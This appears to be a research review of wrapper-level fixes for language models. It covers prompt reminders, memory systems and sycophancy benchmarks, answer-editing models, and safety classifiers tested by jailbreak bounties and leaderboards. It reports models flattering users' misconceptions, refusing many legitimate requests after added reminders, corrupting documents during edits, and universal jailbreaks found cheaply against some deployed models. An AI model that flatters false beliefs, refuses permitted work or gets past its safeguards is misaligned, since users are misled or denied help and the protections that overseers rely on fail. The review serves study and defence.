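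PERG's broken answers are harder to explain as the result of a missed instruction. Most models followed the preference more than 90% of the time, but their answers suffered. Okite and colleagues describe cases in which the preference disrupted the reasoning behind the answer. On questions about popular misconceptions, preferences for context or practical examples did more damage than preferences for clarity, perhaps because they led models to overthink a simple question. Reminding a model of a preference it already follows doesn't address this problem, and asking for accuracy only repeats what the model was already attempting.

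Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and part of the contrast comes from a difference in room for improvement. Llama-3.3 70B could still improve on 96% of disguised requests, but only 5.6% of its PERG answers had broken, some no doubt by chance. Still, the explanation gives engineers a simple test. If a model behaves properly once someone repeats the instruction, it was neglecting the instruction, and a wrapper may be enough.

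A reminder can also make a model refuse more proper requests. With the same added sentence, Gemma-3 27B's acceptance of proper requests fell from 74% to 37%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's fell from 97% to 57%. Mistral 24B had gained in English, but in Hindi its acceptance of proper requests fell from 67% to 19%. All three models refused more off-topic questions, but that doesn't make up for an appointment assistant turning away most patients. GPT-5 gained about three points on the combined score. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 97 without a reminder, so they had little room to improve.

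Lei and colleagues also tried a gentler sentence that asks the model to restate the request in its simplest form before responding. This removes the request's disguise rather than stressing the rules. It raised Llama's combined score by 23 points, and Flash-Lite still accepted 82% of proper requests, but it also lowered Gemma's score.

One lapse can undo much of this. In a two-message test with a human-resources assistant, Llama-3.3 70B normally refused 99.6% of plain off-topic questions. After it had answered one disguised off-topic question, it refused only 53% of the plain ones that followed. The system prompt had not changed, so the model seems to have treated its own earlier answer as a precedent. An operator also cannot simply repeat every rule, because models follow rules less reliably when a system prompt contains more of them.

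### What memory systems leave out

Assistants that remember users across conversations rarely reread the old conversations. Instead, a model extracts short notes from them, and the memory system later retrieves some of those notes. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects sycophancy.

The MIST benchmark starts from 398 questions in science and medicine and 200 moral dilemmas on which people broadly agree. For each, a model wrote a misconception that would lead someone to a particular wrong answer. Two models then played a user and an assistant in a short conversation where the user stated the misconception. The model under test then answered the original question with no history, with the whole conversation in its context, or with notes from one of three commercial memory systems (Mem0, MemOS and Zep).

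The researchers took the questions a model answered correctly with no history and counted how many it switched to the user's wrong answer when given a history. PERG's breakage rate is similar but also counts switches to other wrong answers. With no history, GPT-5.2 switched to the user's wrong answer on about 1% of questions from one run to another, so chance explains very little of the results below.

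GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time on the moral dilemmas after reading the whole conversation. The rate was 18.1% with notes from Zep, 34.3% with MemOS, and 41.2% with Mem0, which left its accuracy at 56% on questions with two options. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 1.6% with the whole conversation to 40.2% with Mem0. The effect was much smaller on science and medicine, where GPT-5.2's rate rose from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%. The paper's summary figure, an increase of up to 40%, is again in percentage points and comes from the worst cases.

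Bensal and colleagues blame extraction for the sycophancy. When a user states a misconception and the assistant corrects it, a system that takes notes mainly on the user keeps the misconception and drops the correction. Mem0 kept an average of 1.3 notes per moral conversation, 47 tokens in all. When the simulated assistant pushed back instead of agreeing, sycophancy with Zep fell from 24.8% to 15.7%, but with Mem0 it fell only from 43.7% to 42.1%. When the user then admitted the mistake, Mem0 recorded the change of mind and its rate dropped to 6.9%.

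A further experiment tested the effect of the notes separately from the effect of how the prompt presented them. On the moral dilemmas, sycophancy was 31.2% with notes under the usual memory heading and 21.4% with the full conversation under the same heading. In a minimal prompt without the heading, the figures were 27.7% and 12.6%. Replacing the notes with the conversation cut sycophancy by 10 to 15 percentage points, and removing the memory heading cut it by another 4 to 9. Extraction looks like the larger cause, but calling a text "memories" evidently gives it some authority too.

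Summaries of the conversation produced roughly half as much sycophancy as the notes at every length the researchers tried, so brevity was not the problem. They then tested three changes to Mem0 and checked each on LoCoMo, a test of recall from long conversations. All figures are percentages.

| Change to Mem0 | Sycophancy, science and medicine | Sycophancy, moral dilemmas | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
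| None | 4.3 | 41.0 | 73.6 |
| A warning that memories may be opinions or misconceptions | 2.4 | 26.5 | 72.6 |
| Notes on the assistant's messages as well as the user's | 2.2 | 20.3 | 75.2 |
| A summary of both sides in place of notes | 1.3 | 12.8 | 75.7 |

The warning, which changes the prompt, helps least. The other two changes restore information lost during extraction, and they also improve recall. Neither is ready for use, and Bensal and colleagues present both as evidence about the cause rather than as products. To get Mem0 to read the assistant's messages, the researchers relabeled them as the user's, so the notes often recorded the misconception and its correction as a single confused opinion held by the user. The summaries can't be updated, so contradictions would accumulate over months of use.

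Even the summaries led to more sycophancy on the moral dilemmas than the whole conversation did (12.8% against about 6%), which is a reason to keep conversations in context where they fit. However, PrefEval found that older models lost track of a preference within ten turns. Deleting what users believe would also remove helpful corrections. When the simulated user was right and the model had been wrong, stored memories moved the model to the correct answer on 38% to 43% of the science questions and on 72% or more of the moral ones.

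### Memories in the wrong place

MIST's notes were about the question, but a memory can be accurate and still not belong in the answer. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures two failures of roughly this kind. In cross-domain leakage, a memory from one part of the user's life inappropriately influences an answer about another, where it is irrelevant. In memory-induced sycophancy, a stored belief or trait leads the model to side with the user when it should answer objectively.

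The benchmark has 200 leakage cases, 200 sycophancy cases, and 100 questions that a model can answer well only by using a memory. Each comes with 4 to 16 memories in the system prompt. Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 53% for leakage, about 98% for sycophancy, and 16.5% for the questions that needed a memory. The table shows some of the spread.

| Model | Leakage | Sycophancy | Failure to use a helpful memory |
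|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 59 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 13 | 88 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 | 87.5 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5 | 100 | 4 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 59 | 96 | 59 |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 91 | 100 | 12 |

The problem here is largely the reverse of the one in PrefEval. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro almost never missed a memory they needed, but they also used memories they should have ignored. Finding the right memory was far easier in this test, since the models had to search a dozen lines in a system prompt rather than 300 turns of chat. GPT-4o seldom used memories it should have ignored, but it missed helpful ones more than half the time, which shows that a model can also avoid misusing memories by neglecting them in general.

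These rates don't tell us how often such failures happen in ordinary use. Pulipaka and colleagues found their cases with an automated search that favored whatever made models fail. They also counted a leakage or sycophancy case as failed if any one of three responses failed. If every response had the same independent chance p of failing, the rate for a case would be

1 − (1 − p)³

so that a rate of 53% corresponds to p of about 22%, and 98% to about 73%. Real cases vary in difficulty, which makes this only a rough conversion, but a single response clearly fails much less often than the headline figure suggests. The rule also hides progress near the top of the scale. A model that improved from p = 90% to p = 70% would go from 99.9% to 97.3%.

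The memories themselves seem to cause the failures. Swapping memories at random between cases cut leakage by a factor of 2 to 12, and removing memories substantially reduced sycophancy. The worst leaks were from memories about education into questions about health.

In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) divide what they call over-personalization a little differently, into irrelevance, sycophancy and repetition. Repetition means giving nearly the same personalized reply to different questions. Their 1,700 test items draw on long dialogues of 20 users, and some are bait items that sound related to one of the user's interests but aren't. They gave six models four kinds of memory and compared each with the same model without memory. With memory, scores fell by 26.2% to 61.1%.

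Part of that fall is to be expected, because a model without memory cannot bring up the user's camping trips. GPT-4o mini without memory scored 99.9 out of 100 for keeping personal details out of unrelated answers. The results on false statements are more informative, since a model can resist those with or without memory. On that test, GPT-4o mini fell from 81 without memory to between 38 and 44 with it.

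The memory systems seem to return something even when nothing they hold is relevant, and the model then seems to rely on it. Per token, models gave the memories more than twice as much attention as the user's question, which suggests, but does not prove, that the memories shaped the answers. Systems with better recall generally did more damage. With GPT-4o mini, simple retrieval of old dialogue did the least damage and answered 49% of questions in the recall test, while MemOS did considerably more damage and answered 78%.

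### Withholding memories or sorting them

The obvious fix is to show the model fewer memories. Pulipaka and colleagues scored each memory by its similarity to the question and passed on only those above a threshold. With a strict threshold, leakage fell from 50% to 0% and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but failure to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%. When a language model chose the memories instead, leakage fell only to 31% and failure to use helpful memories rose only to 27%, while sycophancy hardly changed.

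Similarity to the question is a poor guide to whether a memory should be used. OP-Bench's bait questions closely resemble memories that should not affect the answer, and a helpful memory may share no words with the question. In the generator example, "Has an attached garage" matters because of carbon monoxide, which the user never mentions.

Prompts that govern the use of memory face a similar trade-off. On PersistBench, instructing the model to ignore memories unless they were strictly necessary reduced both failures, but it also reduced useful personalization. The best compromise was a prompt produced by an optimizer program that read failed answers and rewrote the instructions. This prompt instructed the model to separate relevant from irrelevant memories and never treat a user's opinions as fact. Hu and colleagues adapted PrefEval's reminder, self-critique and worked examples to this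 problem and added two methods that condense the memories. The most effective of these improved OP-Bench scores by up to 20%, but often reduced recall, by up to 8.5%. The methods that did not affect recall improved scores by at most 6.7%.

Another option is to keep every memory unchanged but organize them better. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven models on PersistBench. Another model first sorted the memories under headings such as health, employment, finance and housing, and the tested model received them in that form instead of as a flat list.

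Sorting memories under eleven fixed headings reduced leakage by 5.7 percentage points on average. When the sorting model could add its own headings, such as "family", the reduction was 8.8 points, and all seven models improved. DeepSeek V3.2's leakage fell from 69% to 55%. Failure to use helpful memories also fell slightly, from 23.3% to 20.7%, whereas a similarity threshold in the same study raised it to 71.3%. A finer tree of headings and subheadings reduced leakage by 4.2 points on average, less than either flat arrangement.

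Sorting memories takes little effort and seems to do no harm, but average leakage started at 56% and stayed well above 40%. Sorting works best when each memory clearly belongs to one area of life, and some of the most consequential memories don't. For example, "Prefers short, simple answers" would probably go under "personal". A model that ignored that preference when answering a question about housing would keep the carbon monoxide warning, but it would also give long answers to a user who had asked for short ones.

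Sorting the memories under headings had almost no effect on sycophancy, which fell from an average of 96.5% with the flat list to about 95%. Hannoon and colleagues conclude that sycophancy needs some other remedy. PersistBench's scoring could hide a modest gain this close to the ceiling, but there is also a reason to expect none. Headings help a model judge whether a memory is relevant, but a user's mistaken belief about their own profession is relevant to a question about that profession, so the model has to judge whether the belief is true. The changes to Mem0 did reduce sycophancy because the original conversations contained a correction that the system could keep. PersistBench's memories are ready-made, with no discarded correction to restore, so the model has to correct the belief itself.

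## Does a second pass that edits the answer help?

Unlike prompts and memory handling, which act before the model writes, a second-pass editor revises the finished draft. This is appealing because fixing an answer may be easier than writing a good one from scratch, so even a small editor might improve the work of a much larger model.

### Learning to correct a draft

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, trained small editors to do this. They collected about 27,000 questions and had open models such as Alpaca, Vicuna and Llama-2 draft answers. GPT-4, Llama-2 70B and human annotators then revised the drafts to make them more helpful, harmless and honest, leaving a draft alone if it already met the standard. Each training example was a triple of a question x, a draft d and a corrected answer c. The editor μ reads x and d and learns to write c, by minimizing the average of

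−log μ(c | d, x)

This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with the draft added to the prompt. To see why it improves the whole system, let π be the model that writes the drafts. The probability that the system ends up with c is a sum over every draft d′ that π might write, and no single term can exceed the sum:

P(c | x) = Σ μ(c | d′, x) π(d′ | x) ≥ μ(c | d, x) π(d | x)

Taking negative logarithms gives

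−log P(c | x) ≤ −log μ(c | d, x) − log π(d | x)

Only the first term on the right depends on the editor, so training the editor lowers an upper bound on the system's loss. This doesn't require access to the drafting model's weights.

Correcting can be easier to learn than answering because the draft often already contains much of a good answer, which the editor can copy. Ji and colleagues built on this by first training the editor to copy drafts unchanged, then training it to correct them. This warm-up improved the final editor.

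An editor that reads only text can revise the answers of any model. Ji and colleagues trained editors with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters and used each one to edit answers from 11 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, which had written none of the training drafts. They scored each pairing by its margin, the share of comparisons the edited answer won minus the share it lost. The 7-billion editor's average margin on harmlessness was 23.8%. The paper's headline figure for helpfulness, 68.9%, is the average of a test of empathy and a test on dialogue summaries. On two sets of mostly harmful requests, the helpfulness margin was 21.9%, and on one of those sets, editing made the answers of three of the 11 models slightly less helpful.

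The editor helped much less with facts. On TruthfulQA its average margin was 4%, and it made GPT-4 slightly worse. It raised scores on a mathematics test by 12.8% for Llama-2 7B but by only 0.1% for GPT-4. Evidently, a small editor can improve a strong model's behavior but can add few facts that the model lacks.

Length may account for some of the gains, because GPT-4 did much of the judging and the editor made GPT-4's answers 61% longer and more than tripled the length of Claude 2's. But the editor shortened Llama-2 70B's answers, and the edited versions still won most comparisons on empathy. Human judges who didn't know which answers had been edited gave similar margins. These models are all outdated now, and it is unclear whether an editor still helps when the draft is already good.

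### Correcting sentence by sentence

Editing only after the draft is complete makes the user wait. In *Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025), the drafting model instead writes one sentence at a time, the editor copies or rewrites each one, and the drafting model continues from the edited text. This is a borderline system-level fix because the editor intervenes before the answer is finished, although it changes only the text that the drafting model continues from.

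The arrangement lets a correction affect the rest of the answer. In a math problem, for example, the drafting model can base its third step on a corrected second step. An 8-billion-parameter editor raised the accuracy of Llama-3 70B by 3.5 points. With Llama-3 8B, Lou and colleagues also tried training the model directly on data built from the same questions. Supervised fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 0.5 points and direct preference optimization raised it by 0.3, while the editor raised it by 5.8. This result favors wrappers, but it comes from one benchmark and about 3,500 training questions, and better-tuned training might have raised accuracy more.

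Users also see text sooner. With the original Aligner, the wait for the first word was ten times as long.

More rounds of editing did not always improve the answers. With Llama-2 70B, the helpfulness margin peaked at 76% in the third round of corrections and fell to 10% by the tenth, which Lou and colleagues attribute to wordiness. Harmlessness was below the unedited model's in most of the early rounds and above it from the seventh on. The paper's summary figures, 41.2% for helpfulness and 36.0% for harmlessness, come from the seventh round. An operator would have to choose when to stop, and helpfulness and safety peak at different rounds.

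### Drafting without the preference

Pref-Aligner, the wrapper that Okite and colleagues tested on PERG, borrows the idea of correcting a draft but involves no training. The same model writes and edits the draft, using different prompts. It first receives only the question. It then receives the question, the draft and the user's preference, with instructions to adjust the draft "without re-answering the original query" and to return it unchanged if the preference is irrelevant.

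Okite and colleagues give an example in which a model was asked whether evil spirits can possess people. Without a user preference, it correctly answered no. When the user preferred context and background information, it discussed belief in spirits across cultures and then chose yes. Drafting the answer without the preference prevents this kind of error in the draft, but the editing pass could still introduce it.

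If the user who wants short answers asks where to put a generator, the first stage would write a full reply, with the carbon monoxide warning and the distance from doors and windows, and the second stage would shorten it. The draft would at least contain the warning, which a model aiming for brevity from the start may never write. But the Pref-Aligner prompt doesn't specify which parts of a draft to keep, so an editor told that the user likes brevity could cut the warning along with the small talk. Cahyono's two-stage answers, which came from newer models, recovered only part of the missing content.

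The table compares results on PERG with one relevant preference, before and after adding the Pref-Aligner wrapper. All figures are percentages of the questions that the model answered correctly without a preference. The middle column is robustness error minus breakage.

| Model | Wrong answer (breakage) | Right answer, preference missed | Robustness error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 16.8 → 12.5 | 4.1 → 5.6 | 20.9 → 18.1 |
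| Llama-3 70B | 5.6 → 1.1 | 3.4 → 5.4 | 9.0 → 6.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 17.3 → 14.9 | 8.8 → 4.0 | 26.1 → 18.9 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 10.8 → 3.7 | 1.8 → 3.1 | 12.6 → 6.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 26.3 → 30.9 | 7.5 → 2.6 | 33.8 → 33.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 16.4 → 2.4 | 4.1 → 25.0 | 20.5 → 27.4 |
| Janus-7B | 21.9 → 5.2 | 12.7 → 83.7 | 34.6 → 88.9 |

The paper's main text reports only the first four models. Their robustness error fell by 13% to 46%, with an average of 29%. (The text gives averages of 20% and 25%, which don't match its table.) Of the other three models, which appear in the full results, one barely changed and two got worse.

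The total doesn't show that Llama-3 70B's wrong answers nearly disappeared while it missed the preference more often. As a result, over four-fifths of its remaining errors were correct answers in the wrong style. This tradeoff is probably good for medical questions but bad for users who need plain language to understand the answer at all.

Qwen3 8B and Janus-7B show a more extreme version of the same trade-off. They broke few answers but missed the preference far more often, most likely because they tended to return the draft unchanged. An editor that never changed the draft would break almost no answers, because the draft comes from the condition in which the model was right. Judging a two-stage wrapper therefore requires the rate of missed preferences as well as the breakage rate.

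Mistral-7B failed in the opposite way, following preferences better but breaking more answers than before. The increase came from exam questions, where breakage rose from 27.3% to 40.8%. The model had answered these questions correctly without a preference, so the edit probably introduced most of the errors.

PERG's error rates also leave out answers that a preference changes from wrong to right. Counting these, Llama-3 8B gave 99 right answers with an ordinary prompt for every 100 it gave without preferences, but only 91 with Pref-Aligner. Mixtral went from 94 to 90, Gemma-2 from 95 to 97, and Llama-3 70B stayed at 99. So for two of the four headline models, Pref-Aligner lowered both robustness error and total accuracy. Perhaps some preferences had helped these models reason better by leading them to explain more, and Pref-Aligner loses that help because its draft is written without the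 preference.

Pref-Aligner did best when the relevant preference was mixed with five irrelevant ones. Llama-3 70B's robustness error fell from 20.9% to 6.8%, and Mixtral's from 44.9% to 18.9%. The relevant preference seems easier to pick out when there is a finished answer to compare it with. In the test with written mathematics solutions, Pref-Aligner cut Llama-3.1 8B's robustness error from 56.5% to 16.6%.

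Training the model that edits the answer may help more than improving the prompt. In *Reflective Personalization Optimization*, Hao, Tan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 mini write a generic answer and a 7-billion-parameter model rewrite it to suit a user's history. On a movie-tagging task, adding retrieved history to the prompt gave 21% accuracy, an untrained rewriter gave 26%, and a rewriter trained with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning gave 40%. The trained rewriter scored almost the same when three other models wrote the drafts.

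These tasks are scored on how closely the output matches what the user did or wrote, such as the rating they gave a product, so they don't show whether rewriting preserves facts. The near-identical scores could even mean that the final answer depends little on the draft, in which case a careful draft would offer little protection.

### Finding the fault and fixing it

Models are much better at editing an answer to fit a stated preference than at noticing factual errors that need correcting. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gave 34 models 1,000 hard problems, including bar-exam essays and humanities questions, each with a checklist of about ten requirements. A model had up to five attempts at each problem and passed only if its answer met every requirement.

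The table gives the percentage of problems passed. In the unaided revision column, the model had to identify its errors without feedback. In the last column, the researchers told it after each attempt which requirements it had failed.

| Model | First answer | After unaided revision | After revision with the faults named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
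| GPT-4.1 | 23.4 | 21.8 | 95.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 69.7 |

The last column overstates what an editor could do in practice, because many of the checklists came from reference answers and reveal part of the solution. In a fairer comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro saw the whole checklist but not which items it had failed, and still reached 75.8%. When the researchers named only half of the faults, models fixed those and mostly left the others. Unaided revision can also make answers worse. Between its second and third attempts, DeepSeek-R1 changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

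Pref-Aligner's editor can't be relied on to correct a false draft. Its prompt doesn't include that task, and because it is the same model that wrote the draft, it probably lacks the same knowledge. If the first stage recommends running the generator in an open garage, the second may well return the same bad advice in fewer words. An operator who knows what a class of answers must contain can get better results by listing those requirements in the editor's instructions. For household safety, the instructions could require the editor to keep every hazard warning.

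Some preferences also come too late to be useful if only the editor sees them. PERG's preferences concern only presentation, which is the easiest case for an editor. But suppose the user who dislikes jazz asks for a weekend plan in New Orleans. The draft, written without that preference, might build each evening around a jazz club. The editor could delete the clubs, but then the evenings would be empty, and filling them means answering the question again. Diets, budgets and allergies also change what a correct answer is, so they belong in the first prompt.

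An editor is more likely to help when it has information that the draft lacks. *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (2026) tests this on replies that agents wrote about their work. DeepSeek V4 Pro rewrote 256 of them using the full record of the agent's work, so it could explain an unfamiliar name or replace a vague reference with what it referred to. The share of unusable replies fell from 52% to 36%. For Claude Opus 5 it fell from 72% to 47%, and for GPT-5.6 Sol from 25% to 13%. Errors and omissions also fell, from 1.41 to 1.13 per reply. Five human annotators, who didn't know which version they were reading, confirmed that fewer replies failed.

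This is the best evidence so far that editing can help recent models with open-ended text, and that the editor and the agent can come from different companies. But it concerns reports on completed work, where the editor can consult a record of that work, and many chat answers have no such record.

### Errors that the editor adds

Any rewrite can damage something that was right. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured this damage by asking 19 models to make a substantial edit to a document and then undo it. A perfect editor could complete this round trip without loss. After ten round trips, or 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had corrupted 25% of the content on average. After one round trip, the loss was between 3% and 6%, or very roughly 2% to 3% per edit.

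A second pass over a chat answer is closer to the single edit, and probably easier, because the documents were thousands of tokens long and came with distracting material. But the errors were sparse and severe, like a changed quantity in a recipe, and one such error can matter more than clumsy style.

Having another model review the edit doesn't reliably catch errors, especially if the edit is large. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) tested four judge models on passages in which one word had changed the meaning, for example from "often" to "always". The judges saw the change either alone or inside a broader rewrite. The broader rewrite raised the rate of wrongful approval by 23 percentage points for the best judge and 60 for the worst. DeepSeek rejected the change from "often" to "always" when it appeared alone but approved it inside a rewrite, calling it minor. A checklist of things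 to verify cut wrongful approvals to at most one for three of the judges, but Gemma still approved 19 of 80 altered passages.

This is a practical reason to prefer light edits, and it is why an editor has to learn when to leave a draft alone, as Aligner's warm-up stage was meant to teach. *DELA* (2026) gives an example from a diffusion language model, a kind that can revise words anywhere in its draft. A controller first learned how to make edits, but not how to judge whether an edit was worthwhile. On a set of programming problems, it edited every draft, broke 43 correct ones and fixed none. Further training on whether the edited result worked removed most of the harm, and the finished system typically changed only about 6% of each draft it edited.

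Another safeguard is to call the editor only when something is demonstrably wrong, which also avoids a second call for the remaining answers. In *Compile, Don't Memorize* (2026), software checks each draft against explicit rules and requests a correction only if it finds at least two violations. The correcting model receives the list of violations and instructions to make minimal local changes.

The paper says this step can never silently break a correct response, but the rule it describes accepts any correction that isn't empty. Running the same checks on the corrected text, and keeping the draft if the correction does worse, would catch some of the errors the correction introduces. This would work for rules that software can check, such as a required format, but not for a missing warning that nobody thought to write a rule about.

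## What do filters around the model catch, and what do they miss?

A filter only decides whether text may pass, so developers can train a fairly small model to make that decision. The best-documented filters guard specifically against people using an assistant to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

### From written rules to a trained filter

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) describes how Anthropic builds such filters. The process starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of restricted and permitted topics. The one for chemical weapons, for example, restricts acquiring controlled chemicals and permits high-school chemistry, common medicines and the chemistry of cooking. A model without safety training then writes questions on all of these topics, along with harmful and harmless answers. Translations and paraphrases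 make this synthetic training data more varied.

The researchers used the data to train two classifiers. The input classifier reads the prompt and can block it outright. The output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it, and after each token it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. Once the estimate passes a threshold, the software stops the answer. Let y be 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and let pₜ be the estimate after token t. Training minimizes

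λ L + Σₜ −[ y log pₜ + (1 − y) log(1 − pₜ) ]

The sum penalizes the classifier at every token for estimates far from the final label. L, weighted by λ, is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, which helps the classifier keep its general knowledge of language. During training, the researchers gradually replaced pₜ with the highest estimate so far, because the software cannot reverse a decision to stop.

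Adding training data about permitted topics improved the classifiers' robustness by more than 40%, probably because they learned more exactly where the boundary between permitted and prohibited topics lay. The classifiers also worked best when they started from a model that had only been pretrained. Safety training gives a model a standard of what is harmful, which can conflict with the written rules.

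### Tests of the first filters

The paper's two best-known results come from different systems. The first came from a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets past the safeguards on most questions in a field. About 183 of them actively took part, and together they spent an estimated 4,720 hours. Nobody submitted a method that got the model to answer all ten target questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a real product.

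One attack appeared to succeed at first because a flaw in the surrounding software let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer. Even a good classifier can therefore fail to block an answer if the software around it is faulty.

For the other result, Sharma and colleagues built smaller classifiers with a longer list of permitted topics and rules that covered only chemical weapons. They tested them with automated attacks of kinds absent from the training data. The classifiers reduced the share of attacks that succeeded against a newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to less than 5%. On 5,000 real conversations, they raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and increased the computing required by an estimated 23.7%. When the classifiers stop an answer midway, the user has already seen part of it, but in a separate check the stop came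 too late in only 1.17% of attempts.

This second system had a low refusal rate, but human testers did not subject it to the thousands of hours of attacks that the prototype withstood. A third version comes closest to showing both a low refusal rate and resistance to human attacks. It combined the improved methods with rules on the wider range of weapons and refused about 1.74% of traffic. It also did better than the prototype on a sample of the testers' recorded attacks, although the testers had aimed those attacks at the prototype.

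The same sample allows a rare comparison between training and filtering. A model without safety training gave a harmful answer to about 16% of the attacks, and safety training lowered this only to 14%. Adding an input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and using both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. The testers had often watered down their questions to get past the filters, which probably explains why the rate was low even without safety training. The models date from 2024, and safety training may well reduce harmful answers more in current ones.

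### Reading the question and the answer together

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported weaknesses in this design in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The output classifier checked answers without the question, and some answers look harmless on their own. The researchers replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier" that checks the prompt and then checks the answer in light of it. The new classifier took about 50% more compute to run.

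To save money, the system screens every exchange with a cheaper classifier and passes about 10% on to a better one. The first classifier can have a high false-alarm rate because it cannot refuse anything by itself.

In the final version, a linear probe takes over the first stage. It multiplies the guarded model's activations by learned weights and adds up the results. Cunningham and colleagues give an example in which a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token and a small external classifier about 8 billion. Training smooths the probe's score over 16 tokens so that one odd word does not stop an answer. The probe sends about 5.5% of exchanges to an external classifier, and the system then combines their scores:

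final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The table compares the four systems. A serious breach is an attack that gets harmful answers to more than five of eight target questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Cost of the filter (first system = 100) | Serious breaches | Attack prompts | Refusals, % of real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
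| Input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050 |

If the first system raised the cost of running the model by about as much as the 2025 filters did, the last one raises it by less than 1%. Some of this saving comes from newer models and better software rather than from the two-stage design.

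The gain in protection is less certain because the counts are small. At the first system's rate, 198,000 prompts would produce 3.7 serious breaches on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. Pooling the three newer systems gives stronger evidence, with 8 breaches in 993,000 prompts against the first system's 13 in 695,000. However, the guarded models, the questions and the rewards for testers did not stay the same throughout.

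Cunningham and colleagues also compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. The 0.38% was an increase in refusals, measured on a small sample with a different filter. The comparison in the table is fairer. It shows that refusals fell from 0.073% to 0.050%, although the final system refused slightly more than the one before it.

Defenses that pass fixed tests often fail against attackers who adapt to them. Expert testers outside the reward program found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, though it took them much effort and automated tools.

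### Why independent errors matter

Combining the probe with the small external classifier worked better than combining two external classifiers, even though the second pair takes more compute to run. Cunningham and colleagues attribute this to the errors each classifier makes. On attack attempts, the two external classifiers tended to rank the same exchanges as suspicious. The probe's ranking overlapped less with theirs, even though the probe was trained on the same kind of data.

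An invented example shows why this helps. Two filters each miss 100 of 1,000 attacks, and the software blocks whatever either of them flags. If m is the miss rate of each filter and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share of attacks that gets past both is

m² + ρ m(1 − m)

| Correlation between misses (ρ) | Attacks that get past both, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10 |
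| 0.3 | 37 |
| 0.8 | 82 |

The second filter stops 90 of the 100 attacks that the first one missed if the two filters' errors are independent, but only 18 if the errors have a correlation of 0.8.

More independent filters also block more harmless messages between them, because their false alarms overlap less. Suppose each filter wrongly flags 10 of 10,000 harmless messages, and a flag from either one blocks the message. The pair blocks 12 of them at a correlation of 0.8 and about 20 at zero. Averaging the two scores, as Anthropic's system does, reduces this problem because a low score from one filter can offset a high score from the other. In the comparison above, the researchers set every classifier and every pair to refuse 0.1% of the same collection of ordinary chats, so the better pair's advantage did not come from refusing more.

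A probe presumably makes different errors from an external classifier because it uses the guarded model's internal representation of the text, while the classifier processes the text separately. Kramár and colleagues likewise found that their probes for Gemini complement text classifiers, but that both perform poorly on inputs that differ from the training data. An unfamiliar style of request might therefore get past both, so their errors would be least independent on the requests where a second filter is most needed.

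### Large differences between deployed systems

Only some assistants have good filters. In July 2026, the nonprofit FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which compares the safeguards of four developers' models. FAR.AI built a toolkit that automatically combines known building blocks into new attacks, and sent several hundred thousand prompts. It then estimated how much an attacker with the same toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, here meaning one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field.

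Finding a universal jailbreak, an attack that worked in every field tested, cost $58 for Grok 4.5, and finding one for cyberattacks alone cost $24. Breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one with this method would cost more than $14,000, over 240 times as much as for Grok 4.5.

These prices are for an attacker who puts in little effort. Skilled attackers who learned from their results found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks in some models. The $14,000 is the limit of the test, so the actual prices for the two strongest models are unknown and could differ greatly. FAR.AI says every weakness it found belongs to a known class with an existing defense, so the developers of the weaker models could have done better with methods already in use elsewhere.

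More recent models still vary in how often their safeguards fail. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that a single attempt would break a model's safeguards on chemical weapons at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If each attempt had the same independent chance, 50 attempts would succeed at least once about half the time against Astra and 95% of the time against Neon. Real attempts are not independent, and a company can close the account of someone who keeps trying. One successful attempt is also much less than a universal jailbreak.

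### Refusals by the model and blocks by the service

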